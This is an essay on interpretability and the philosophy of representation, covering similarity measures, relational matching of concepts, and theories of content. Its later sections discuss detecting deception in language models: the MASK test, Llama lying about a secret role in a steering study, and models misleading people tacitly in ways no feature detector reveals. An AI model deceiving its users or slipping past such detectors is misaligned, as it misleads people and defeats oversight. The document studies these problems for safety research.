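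Networks can also be compared with brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains share the representation on which networks are converging, larger and more broadly trained models should match brain activity better. The measure makes some difference here too. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), CKA and RSA gave similar results across brain regions, with a correlation of 0.91. But CKA gave a higher match than RSA for a region involved in recognising objects, and a lower one for the regions that process vision earliest. The choice of measure could therefore change which part of the brain appears most similar to a network.

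Networks may share concepts that people lack, so agreement among networks doesn't guarantee agreement with people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that training data inherit structure from the world and that networks generalise by learning that structure. They treat the claim that people can understand what the networks have learned as a further conjecture, and point out that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to us.

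Networks can also share a mistake. If ten networks learned from the chest X-rays in which every opaque lung came with one hospital's markings, all ten could learn to detect the markings. They would have the same nearest neighbours and matching SAE entries, and they would also agree with the radiologists on those images. On an unmarked image of an opaque lung, the networks would still agree with one another but not with the radiologists.

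## Can the pattern of relations among concepts fix which is which?

Researchers who compare how two networks represent the same X-rays know which activation in each network came from which image. Without that record, they could try to pair the activations by similarity alone, choosing the pairing under which the similarities within one set best match those within the other. Structuralists make a stronger claim. They hold that a state counts as "red" because of its similarities to other states, near orange and far from green, so any system with a state in the same position has a "red" too.

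In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman pointed out that a mental representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more like the representation of a rectangle than like that of a taste. They called this match between the relations among things and the relations among their representations a second-order isomorphism. In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues describe RSA as a search for a second-order isomorphism. But researchers who use RSA already know which items to pair.

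### When is the match unique?

Suppose one system has three states, A, B and C, with similarities AB = 0.9, BC = 0.9 and AC = 0.2. A second system has states X, Y and Z, with XY = 0.9, YZ = 0.9 and XZ = 0.2. There are six ways to pair the states of one system with those of the other. We score each pairing by adding the squared differences between matching similarities, so zero is a perfect fit. The last column gives the scores if BC and YZ are both 0.7 instead.

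| Pairing | Error if BC = 0.9 | Error if BC = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A–X, B–Y, C–Z | 0 | 0 |
| A–Z, B–Y, C–X | 0 | 0.08 |
| A–Y, B–X, C–Z | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| A–X, B–Z, C–Y | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| A–Y, B–Z, C–X | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| A–Z, B–X, C–Y | 0.98 | 0.78 |

When BC is 0.9, swapping A and C changes nothing, and two pairings fit perfectly. When BC is 0.7, only one does.

A perfect match between two systems is unique exactly when the first system has no symmetry, meaning no way to rearrange its states that preserves every similarity. If two different pairings both fit perfectly, following one from the first system to the second and the other back rearranges the first system's states without changing any similarity, so the system has a symmetry. Conversely, each symmetry gives another perfect pairing. In identifiability terms, the relations fix the match up to the system's symmetries.

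Twelve hues evenly spaced around a circle would have 24 symmetries, because we could turn the circle to any of twelve positions, with or without flipping it. Naming one hue would leave two possible matches, and naming a second would normally settle the rest. Human colour experience is less regular. For example, pure yellow is much lighter than pure blue, so swapping them would put yellow too far from white.

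Noise makes nearly symmetrical systems hard to match. Suppose BC is 0.7, but measurement noise changes XY from 0.9 to 0.78 and YZ from 0.7 to 0.82. The correct pairing now has an error of 0.029 and the swapped one 0.013, so the best fit is wrong. In this example, the wrong pairing fits better whenever noise makes YZ larger than XY.

### Which relation?

So far we have taken the similarities as given. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed why this assumption matters when he criticised Bertrand Russell's claim that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that any collection with enough members can have any structure we like. For example, we can define a relation on three pebbles, P, Q and R, that assigns 0.9 to P and Q, 0.7 to Q and R, and 0.2 to P and R. The pebbles then have the same structure as A, B and C. So if we say only that some relation gives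 a collection this structure, we have said little more than that it has three members.

Structuralists therefore have to say which relation counts. Someone who accepts Lewis's natural properties could insist on a natural relation, but researchers usually pick a measure of distance or angle, and their choice can change the match. In the earlier example, a layer has one neuron for dogs and one for outdoor scenes, and is stretched tenfold along the "dog" axis in one version and along the "outdoors" axis in the other. If we match the two versions by distance, without the labels, any pairing that preserves every distance will match the two dog photographs in the first version with either the two outdoor scenes or the two indoor scenes in the second.

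Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), applies a similar idea to language. Suppose the world contains a dog called Rex, who barks, and a cat called Tom, who doesn't. We can reinterpret the language so that "Rex" refers to Tom, "Tom" refers to Rex, and "barks" applies only to Tom. "Rex barks" is still true and "Tom barks" is still false. We can do the same with any number of objects and every word in the language, and each sentence will keep its truth value. Putnam concluded that the truth values of all our sentences don't determine what our words refer to.

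Putnam's swap works even if the world has no symmetries, because it changes what "barks" applies to as well as what the names refer to. Researchers who match two networks rule out this kind of change by calculating distance the same way in both, so only true symmetries can produce rival matches. Putnam would reply that any sentence we add to fix the meaning of "distance" is open to reinterpretation too. This reply has less force here, since the researcher measures the distances rather than inferring them from sentences. But his argument still applies to what the matched states are about, because a match pairs points in one network with points in another and doesn't link either to things in the world, such as dogs.

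### Fodor and Lepore against Churchland

The philosopher Paul Churchland long defended a theory of meaning based on positions in a neural network's activation space. In *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), he treats concepts as important points, regions or paths in that space, and measures how similar two people's concepts are by comparing the geometry of their spaces. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to an earlier version of the theory in 1992. They argued that two concepts can be close together only if they are in the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same. Churchland would therefore need an account of sameness of meaning before he could compare two people's concepts.

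Laakso and Cottrell (1998) answered in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that the dimensions don't have to match, or even be equal in number. As in RSA, they correlated the Euclidean distances between activations in one network with those in another.

Laakso and Cottrell tested this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the original measurements of light at different wavelengths in several ways, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species. Networks that used the same encoding had correlations above 0.87 with one another, and networks that used three different encodings of the measurements had correlations above 0.8.

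The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the three encodings were already alike. Two of them had a correlation of nearly 1, and the third had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. A fourth encoding was very different, since it gave only each sample's number in a list sorted by colour. In a second experiment, the distances in networks trained on this encoding had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those in networks trained on the measurements. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this low correlation to the shorter training. Differences in network size mattered much less, as networks with three to ten hidden neurons had an average correlation of 0.93 if they shared an encoding.

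Churchland called the method a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it answered a different question. A dimension in a neural space measures how active a neuron is, while a dimension in a semantic space measures a property someone attributes to a thing, such as how heavy they take it to be. So a method can find corresponding brain states in two people without showing that those states have the same meaning.

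Fodor and Lepore give the example of two people who agree exactly about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are. One of them also has a dimension for animacy, and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Fodor and Lepore doubt that the two have similar concepts of a rock, even though the smaller space fits inside the larger one. Their wider worry is about people whose different histories give them different background knowledge. They named this the collateral information problem, and *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* discusses it.

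The rock example is a good objection to comparing only the dimensions that two people share, but Laakso and Cottrell's measure uses every dimension. If you think rocks are animate and hammers aren't, the extra dimension moves your rock away from your hammer, while mine stay close together. Our distances then no longer match, so the correlation between them falls. But nothing in the measure determines how far the correlation can fall before our concepts are different.

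Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of meaning would be much use even if we had it. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Like Goodman, they insist that similarity, unlike identity, is always similarity in some respect, and that which respect it is can matter.

Laakso and Cottrell labelled each activation with the colour sample that produced it, and used these labels to decide which distances to compare. The philosopher Evan Tiffany complained that this looks like cheating if meaning is supposed to depend only on relations inside the network. Churchland concedes that the earlier comparisons relied on such labels, but argues that they are unnecessary. In his example, two networks recognise faces from four families, and each network has one point for each family's typical face. If we remove the family names and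 try to match the points by their distances, there are 24 possible pairings. Only one pairing can fit perfectly if the six distances between the points are all different, but all 24 fit if the four points are equally far apart.

### A program that translates without labels

Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, wrote a program for this kind of matching. They imagine two people, Joan and John, who both have a concept of a mushroom, but Joan thinks mushrooms grow from spores and John thinks they grow from seeds. Fodor had argued that we can't explain what they share by counting their common beliefs, because we would first have to know that those beliefs have the same content. The program, called ABSURDIST, avoids this circularity because its only inputs are the distances among Joan's concepts and the distances among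 John's.

ABSURDIST gives every possible pair of concepts a strength between 0 and 1, starting near 0.5, and updates all the strengths together. When both systems have n concepts, the support for matching Joan's concept q with John's concept x is

R(q, x) = Σ e^(−|D(q, r) − D(x, y)|) C(r, y) / (n − 1)

where D is the distance between two concepts in the same system, C is the current strength of a match, and the sum runs over all the other concepts r and y. If q is 7 units from r and x is 7.5 units from y, the exponential is 0.61. If the distances are 7 and 10, it is only 0.05. Multiplying by C means that a similar distance counts for more if r and y already seem to match. Each match also weakens its rivals, such as a match between q and some other concept of John's.

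Because ABSURDIST works out all the matches together, it can tell apart two concepts that have exactly the same set of distances to their neighbours. In one test, two points in a five-point system were each 187, 278, 333 and 400 units from the other four. It matched them correctly every time, because the neighbours at those distances had different places in the system.

Goldstone and Rogosky represented concepts as points scattered at random over a square 1,000 units wide, with Euclidean distance as the relation between them. They then copied the points and moved each copy slightly. With 0.3% noise, the program matched every point correctly less than half the time for systems of three points, 74% of the time for five and 92% for fifteen. Adding concepts creates more opportunities for error, but it also gives each concept a more distinctive set of relations.

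With 0.6% noise, the success rate for fifteen points dropped to 17%. This is still far above chance, since fifteen points allow more than a trillion pairings, but the noise is small. If the percentages refer to the width of the square, 0.6% is 6 units. Part of the drop may come from the program's formula, in which support falls sharply when distances differ by a few units. Another method might do better with the same distances.

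Goldstone and Rogosky then gave the program outside help, or external grounding, by setting the strength of one correct match to 1 at the start. Without this help, the program matched 31% of points correctly in tests with fifteen points and 0.6% noise. Correcting that one match alone would have raised this to 35.6%, but accuracy rose much more because each correct match helped the program find others. In another test, the program used the points' positions in the square as well as their distances from one another. It did better with both than with either alone, even though the total weight of the evidence was the same.

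Goldstone and Rogosky conclude that relations inside a system and links to the outside world strengthen each other. They call the result a correspondence, which is stricter than similarity. John's concept of an alligator may be very similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond if John's concept of a crocodile is a better match. On this account, Joan and John can share the concept of a mushroom without agreeing about spores. They acknowledge that the program can match Joan's concept to John's without revealing that either is about mushrooms.

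### Words, pictures, colours and text

The copies in these tests came from the original points, so a good match had to exist. In *Learning as the unsupervised alignment of conceptual systems* (2020), Brett Roads and Bradley Love asked whether real data also have a good match. They built one system from words that occur together in text and another from objects that occur together in photographs, then correlated the similarities in the two systems. The correct pairing of words with objects tended to give a higher correlation than pairings with some of the names shuffled. Larger systems were easier to align, as in the ABSURDIST tests, and so were the concepts that children learn early. These results show that the relations contain information about the correct pairing, but it is harder to find that pairing among all the alternatives without being given any of it.

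Genji Kawakita and colleagues took on the harder task for colour in *Is my "red" your "red"?* They asked people to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from dozens of colours, and pooled the ratings within groups. They then used a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which looks for the pairing that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Tᵢₖ Tⱼₗ

Here D and D′ are the dissimilarities within each group, and T gives how much of each colour in one group is assigned to each colour in the other. If T is restricted to one-to-one pairings, this is the same error as in our example with A, B and C. The method correctly matched the colours of two groups with typical colour vision, but failed to match those of a typical group and a colour-blind group.

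The match between typical groups is good evidence that human colour similarities are not very symmetrical. It also makes a simple exchange of red and green unlikely, if such an exchange would show up in people's ratings. If someone's experiences were exchanged but stood in all the same relations, the ratings would be the same and no method of this kind could detect the exchange. Structuralists would say there is then nothing to detect. Pooling the ratings reduces noise, so a match between groups doesn't guarantee a match between any two individuals.

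Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their method, vec2vec, translates the vectors one model assigns to texts into those another model would assign, without any examples of the same text encoded by both. The researchers trained it to map vectors from each model into a shared space and out again, with three aims: to make translated vectors indistinguishable from real ones, to recover the original vector after a translation there and back, and to preserve the similarities between texts. A translated vector was often close enough to the second model's own vector for the same text to identify that text.

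Vec2vec uses more than a table of similarities, because it can also learn which regions of each space contain many texts and which are almost empty. The models it translates between all learned from human writing, and people built them to place texts with similar meanings close together. Its success therefore suggests that the geometry of such models has few symmetries, at least for the kinds of text tested, but we can't assume the same of every layer in every network.

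### How ambiguous is a network?

A match can be more or less certain, and Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, proposes to measure this as the uncertainty that remains about a state's interpretation I once we know the representation R. This is the conditional entropy

H(I | R) = −Σ p(i | R) log₂ p(i | R)

averaged over representations. In our first example, where AB and BC are both 0.9, B can match only Y, so its ambiguity is zero. A could equally well match X or Z, so its ambiguity is 1 bit. Lowering BC to 0.7 removes the ambiguity.

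Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, then shuffled the ten output neurons and tried to work out which digit each one stood for. The method related neurons by the cosine between their incoming weights and used no activations. Lässig averaged these cosines over five networks with known labels to make a reference, then tried all 3,628,800 ways of pairing a new network's neurons with the digits and kept the pairing that best fitted the reference.

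| Training | Neurons identified | Reduction in ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | at least 0.1% |
| Standard | 38% | at least 12% |
| With dropout | 100% | 100% |

Chance is 10%. Dropout switches off a random share of the hidden neurons at each training step, here 20%, which forces the network to spread information more widely. Networks trained with and without dropout recognised digits about equally well, so their accuracy did not show how ambiguous their neurons were. With standard training, the correct pairing fitted only slightly better than many wrong ones, which is the problem of near-symmetry again. The perfect score comes from only ten test networks, so the test may have been too small to reveal some remaining ambiguity.

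Lässig also repeated the test with fewer output neurons. The method did no better than chance with two neurons, because the cosine between them is the same in either order. Its advantage over chance grew steadily with the number of neurons. The method worked between networks with different hidden layers too, so the pattern does not depend closely on the architecture.

Which training method leaves less ambiguity depends on the layer. In a separate experiment, Lässig trained a decoder to predict how far each input neuron's pixel was from the centre of the image, again using only cosines between weights. The decoder explained 84% of the variation in distance in networks with standard training and 70% in networks with dropout.

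Lässig answers the objection that the method brings in an outside interpretation by saying that the method discovers a structure already present in the networks. This is right about the pattern of cosines, which the new networks share with the reference, but the names of the digits come from the five labelled networks. Lässig acknowledges that the experiments measure H(I | R, C), where C is context such as the kind of network and the task, and suggests that a decoder trained on many kinds of network might learn to infer the context too. In support of this suggestion, a classifier identified with 99.8% accuracy, from the output weights, whether a network trained with dropout had learned digits or items of clothing.

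But that classifier also learned from labelled examples. Suppose someone had labelled the neuron for threes "7" and the neuron for sevens "3" in the reference networks. Every cosine would be the same and the best pairing would fit just as well, but the method would label the neuron for threes "7" in every new network.

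## What could make one reading of an internal state the correct one?

If someone swapped the names of the neurons for threes and sevens in a set of digit-recognising networks, we could not detect the mistake from the relations among the neurons. We could detect it by showing a network a handwritten three, which would activate the neuron named "7". This suggests that an internal state means whatever activates it. Philosophers have spent decades trying to turn this idea into a theory, and the difficulties they encountered also arise when we label a network's features.

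### Vehicles and contents

Such a theory has to explain how a vehicle, the part of the network that represents something, gets its content. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams treats finding a vehicle and finding its content as separate research questions.

We can know which activations carry a representation (its vehicle) without knowing what they represent (its content). Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) that one vehicle can carry several contents. For example, the same activations might carry both whether each noun is singular or plural and the grammatical structure of the sentence. Williams and colleagues note that a state could represent a property or a whole proposition, such as that the house is on fire. They also note that believing this proposition is very different from intending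 to make it true.

### Cats and cat-like foxes

Suppose a state in an image classifier is active for cats and also for foxes photographed in poor light. In 1987 Jerry Fodor asked what could justify saying that the state means "cat" and that its activation for foxes is a mistake. If a state means whatever activates it, this one means "cat or cat-like fox", and its activation for foxes is correct. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the unwanted content joins two properties with "or". As Landau and Keren explain, he also saw a problem in that the content could instead be something on the causal path between the animal and the state, such as the light the animal reflects or the image this light forms.

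Informational theories say that a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke does about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that these theories explain why probes matter, since a successful probe shows that the activations carry information about a concept. But a state can carry more information about a disjunction of concepts than about either concept alone. Suppose 1,000 photographs include 100 of cats and 20 of cat-like foxes, and a state is active on exactly those 120. Our uncertainty about whether a photograph shows a cat is 0.47 bits before we look at the state and 0.08 bits on average afterwards, so the state carries 0.39 bits about "cat". It carries 0.53 bits about "cat or cat-like fox", which it tracks perfectly. A researcher who chose the label with the most information would therefore choose "cat or cat-like fox" over "cat".

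In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) accept that a purely informational notion of representation lets one state have many contents at once. Their example is a cell in the primary visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a bit of texture. They still find the notion useful for work that doesn't depend on which content is correct, such as measuring how much information a layer keeps.

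### What is the state for?

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so pumping is the heart's function. Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and others applied this idea of function to meaning, in theories called teleosemantics. On their view, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and its history determines that function. If animals evolved a state because it helped them respond to cats, the state is in error when a fox activates it.

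Donald Davidson's Swampman is a well-known challenge to these theories. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a person. The copy behaves just as the person would, but it has no history, so on the classical theory its states have no content. The same could happen to a network if a random number generator produced the exact weights of a trained classifier. Every probe and intervention would give the same result on both networks, but on the classical theory only the trained one would have states that mean "cat". If history determines content, experiments on a network's present workings may not be enough to reveal what its states mean.

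Nicholas Shea keeps the idea of function but does not require evolution. On his account, a state represents something if it has a relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as a correlation, and internal processes use that relation to perform a task. A process such as natural selection or learning must have stabilised that task. Shea accepts that Swampman starts without settled contents, but thinks he would gain them by learning from feedback.

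Training a network is also a kind of learning. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report an argument by Mollo and Millière that training selects internal states for their effects and so gives them functions. A state that responds to the wrong thing would then be in error, as a solution to Fodor's problem requires.

Whether the training history favours the reading "cat" depends on the training data. If the data included dark photographs of foxes labelled "fox", responding to them as cats increased the loss, and we have good reason to call those responses errors. If the data included no foxes, training rewarded "cat" and "cat or cat-like fox" equally, along with "pointed ears and whiskers" if every cat had both, so the history leaves several readings open.

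The answer also depends on how we describe the task. In Baker and colleagues' example of a rat in a maze, the texture of the walls is irrelevant if the rat's task is to get through the maze, but it may matter if the task is to find food, because the rat might be able to climb a rough wall. Language models have several candidate tasks. Harding notes that they are trained in stages with different objectives, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count too. If the relevant task is predicting the next word, a state might have the function of tracking text about cats rather than cats.

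### Three tests for a language model

Harding avoids this difficulty by choosing the task at the start, then gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property:

- **Information.** A probe can predict the property from the activations, including on inputs it wasn't trained on.
- **Use.** Making the property harder to read from an activation, while leaving other properties alone, makes the output worse in the expected way.
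- **Misrepresentation.** The activation can be wrong about the property, and correcting it improves the output.

When we test a reading by removing information, the output has to change in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time, and we want to know whether it uses the subject's grammatical number. If removing that information makes the two verbs equally likely, the model probably used it. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time, we have probably disturbed something else.

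To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. One explanation is that BERT has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we would change the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without changing the probes' outputs for other properties. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, that supports the explanation.

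A single probe might not read the property the way the later layers do, so Harding requires these changes to show up in every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. She suggests using only linear probes and preferring small ones. These restrictions also address another problem, which is that unrestricted alignment maps can find almost any algorithm in a network.

In our cat example, both labels pass the information test. The use test can't easily separate them, because they disagree about only 20 of the 1,000 photographs, and an edit that hides the property one label describes will usually hide the other property too. Harding acknowledges that researchers can control for only a finite list of other properties, and that some properties they should include may be "alien", with no familiar name.

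A better test is to edit the activation for a fox until probes no longer detect "cat", then check whether the classifier stops calling the fox a cat. If the state had misrepresented the fox, we would expect it to stop. But someone who prefers the disjunctive reading could say that the state was correct and the error arose in the later layers. Based on Harding's account, one could reply that what matters is how the later layers use the state, and they use it to answer "cat". This reply is persuasive once we agree that the task is to name cats. If the task were to find any small animal with a pointed face, the same response to a fox would be correct.

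*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a general theory should not make representation relative to a task, and drops the misrepresentation condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds that condition redundant for identifying beliefs. But we need it to choose between labels, because labels often disagree only in cases of error.

### Should we prefer the more natural label?

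When two labels fit an internal state equally well, we might choose the one that names the more natural property, in Lewis's sense. "Cat" seems more natural than "cat or cat-like fox", since cats share ancestry and anatomy. The same rule would favour "V shape" over "cat or car" for the neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

Naturalness can also mislead us. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) mentions a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If every wolf in the test photographs stood in snow, the labels "wolf" and "snow" would fit equally well, and anyone who preferred biological kinds would choose "wolf". Testing the classifier on a wolf on grass would reveal the mistake, so naturalness is a poor substitute for such a test.

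Choosing the most natural label might still help when no test can decide between labels, but this assumes that the network groups things as we do. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people don't have. He cites evidence that image classifiers rely on texture patterns that predict an object's class but that people don't use. Some philosophers think patterns like these could correspond to real scientific kinds we haven't discovered. If so, the most natural concept might be one we have no word for, and choosing the most natural label from our own list would be a mistake.

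### Letting the purpose decide

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They point out that biologists explain the same animal at many levels. A neuron's firing is a simple step in one explanation, while another explains it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Neither level is the true one, and which matters more depends on what the biologist wants to know. They think the same is true of descriptions of networks.

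On this pragmatist view, some labels are still better than others. Suppose someone needs a cat detector whose detections are correct at least 95% of the time. Our state meets that standard on a pet photo website with no pictures of foxes. It fails on the 1,000 photographs above, where only 100 of its 120 detections, or 83%, are correct. The person's purpose determines the standard and the relevant photographs, but whether the state meets the standard is a fact about the network.

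Researchers could choose a purpose after seeing which one makes their result look good. They could call a "cat detector" that fails on wildlife photographs a success by deciding afterwards that it was only meant for pets. Having many features makes this easier. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that the usual ways of validating features don't control the share of false discoveries. If someone tests 32,768 unrelated features against a concept and each has a 1% chance of passing by luck, about 328 will pass. Trying several scores, thresholds and data sets makes lucky passes even more likely.

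Researchers can guard against this by stating the purpose, the scoring method and the range of inputs before they see the results, and by testing the chosen feature on new data. These steps don't help if the purpose was too narrow from the start. For example, someone who wants to know whether a model deceives its users learns little from a detector that works only when the model has been told to lie.

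### A feature labelled "deception"

Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a language model has a feature that an automatic labeller labels "deception". The feature is active in the audit data when the model plays a character who lies, and inactive when the model answers questions truthfully as itself. The label fits the data, but so do "saying what is false" and "writing fiction".

Real data sets can have the same weakness. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) defines deception as deliberately giving a false answer to a prompt that requires a false statement. A model that does this is following an instruction and may not mislead anyone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

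Smith and colleagues discuss a prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, in which the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and gaze and a false assurance that all was well. This response would count as dishonest under MASK, but Smith and colleagues think Gemini may have treated the prompt as a writing exercise. When they asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

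New inputs can separate the labels. The table shows what each label predicts for our feature.

| Input | "Saying what is false" | "Writing fiction" | "Trying to mislead" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play whose characters recite only true facts | inactive | active | inactive |
| List of false statements for a true-or-false quiz | active | inactive | inactive |
| Lie to a user in an ordinary conversation | active | inactive | active |
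| True answer that leaves out a fact in order to mislead | inactive | inactive | active |

The play is a less certain test than the quiz because some people would count all fiction as false. An honest mistake would also be a useful test, since the model would be stating something false that it represents as true. An encyclopedia article about fraud would be another, because a feature that represents the topic of deception could be active whenever the model reads or writes about deception, even if it isn't deceiving anyone.

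Some of these inputs are hard to label, because we can't call a statement a lie without knowing that the model believes it is false. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, and they think the prompt may have changed what it believed about itself. If it did, Gemini's claim to be Qwen was false but honest. They argue that for current models there may sometimes be no fact about whether a response was strategically deceptive. If so, more evidence would not settle these cases, because they are indeterminate in Quine's sense.

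Changing the situation can provide better evidence of intent. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. It might want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it might just have learned that whining opens the door. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Similarly, we could tell the model that the user already knows the truth. A model that was lying to mislead the user would have less reason to continue, while one that was writing fiction or following an instruction could carry on. A feature for trying to mislead should become less active in the lying model, and a feature for fiction should not change.

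We can also change the feature itself. If we raise it during a factual conversation, added dialogue and stage directions would support the reading "writing fiction", while false answers in the model's usual style would support "saying what is false". Lamsiyah and colleagues explain how to keep the SAE's reconstruction error from affecting such tests. Suppose an activation has a value of 10 along some axis, the SAE reconstructs it as 9, and our feature contributes 3 of that. If we switch the feature off and insert the new reconstruction, the value falls from 10 to 6, but one unit of that drop comes from the SAE's error. Subtracting 3 from the original activation gives 7, which removes only the feature's contribution.

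Which evidence we need depends on what we claim about the feature:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It detects deception | It separates deceptive responses from honest ones in new settings, including fiction and honest mistakes, and does so at least as well as a probe on the original activations |
| It can steer deception | Changing it alters how often the model deceives, more than an equally large change to an unrelated feature does, without damaging other abilities |
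| It mediates the model's decision to deceive | Copying its value from a deceptive run into an honest one, and the reverse, changes the decision as predicted, through a pathway that the model normally uses |

A feature can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared how well SAE features and the original activations detect deception in Gemma-2-27B, using only one layer. The SAE features usually did about as well or slightly worse, so they preserved the information but gave no clear advantage.

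*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested steering in a game where Llama 3.3 70B had a secret role and lied about it. Neither amplifying nor fully suppressing features with labels such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods" stopped the lies. This is good evidence that the labels were an unreliable guide to controlling the model's behavior. It is weaker evidence that the features played no part in the lies, because other parts of the model may have compensated when they were suppressed. The labels might also have described text about deception, which would explain why changing the features didn't affect the model's own honesty.

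### States with no human name

Each label so far came from a list of existing words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that existing words don't cover some of the concepts networks use. They mention move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts and may have reflected a pattern that people still haven't identified. Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters, so people can learn at least some of the concepts that are new to them.

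Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for such concepts, and also for concepts that a familiar word seems to fit. For example, a neuron in an OpenAI model tracks whether a text is positive or negative. They would call what it represents "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has checked. Our feature could be called "deception_M" until someone has done the tests.

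They also teach models new words by adding a vector for each word to the model's vocabulary and training only that vector. One word stood for a human idea of how long a response should be, and using it in a prompt changed the length of the model's answers. Another, "good_M", stood for the model's own standard of a good response, and the model's answers to prompts containing it helped show what that standard was.

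One objection is that we could describe any machine concept in existing words, even if the description were long. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a short word is easier to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat", and that people would find it tedious to repeat a paragraph each time. This shows that a new word would be convenient, but not what it would mean. If "cat_M" simply meant "whatever activates this state", the state could never misrepresent anything, which is Fodor's problem again. The word becomes informative when people can predict which new inputs it applies to. The chess study comes closer to this, because a grandmaster who has learned a concept can try to use it in positions that nobody has explained.

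### Does every concept need a feature?

Naming a network's features would give us a complete account of the network only if there were nothing else to find. The strong feature hypothesis is roughly that everything a network computes consists of operations on directions in its activation space, and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. There is plenty of evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent many concepts as directions, but finding many such directions doesn't show that nothing else matters to the computation.

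An internal state can have a clear function without representing anything in the input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but someone who looked only at the program's inputs and outputs would struggle to see what the counter was for. Networks might contain similar states, and someone who labels each feature by the texts that activate it could easily miss what those states do.

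A system may also have knowledge that isn't stored in any of its internal states. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can represent something tacitly, through how it behaves as a whole. AlphaZero might choose one chess move over another because a search through many continuations favoured it, although it stores no explicit reason for the choice. Dennett also thought that explicit representations can't explain everything. If a player chooses a move by consulting a mental picture of the board, we still have to explain how they get from the picture to the move. Similarly, finding a feature for Arabic text shows where a network records that a text is in Arabic, but not how it identified the language.

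Even a complete map of a network might not explain its behavior. Hewitt and colleagues note that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still can't explain much of what the worm does. For someone looking for deception, a more specific worry is that a model may represent it only tacitly. Bacteria behave in ways that help them leave more descendants, but they probably have no internal state that stands for this goal. A model could likewise mislead people systematically through many small habits, without any state that stands for deception, so a researcher could label every feature correctly and not find one for deception.
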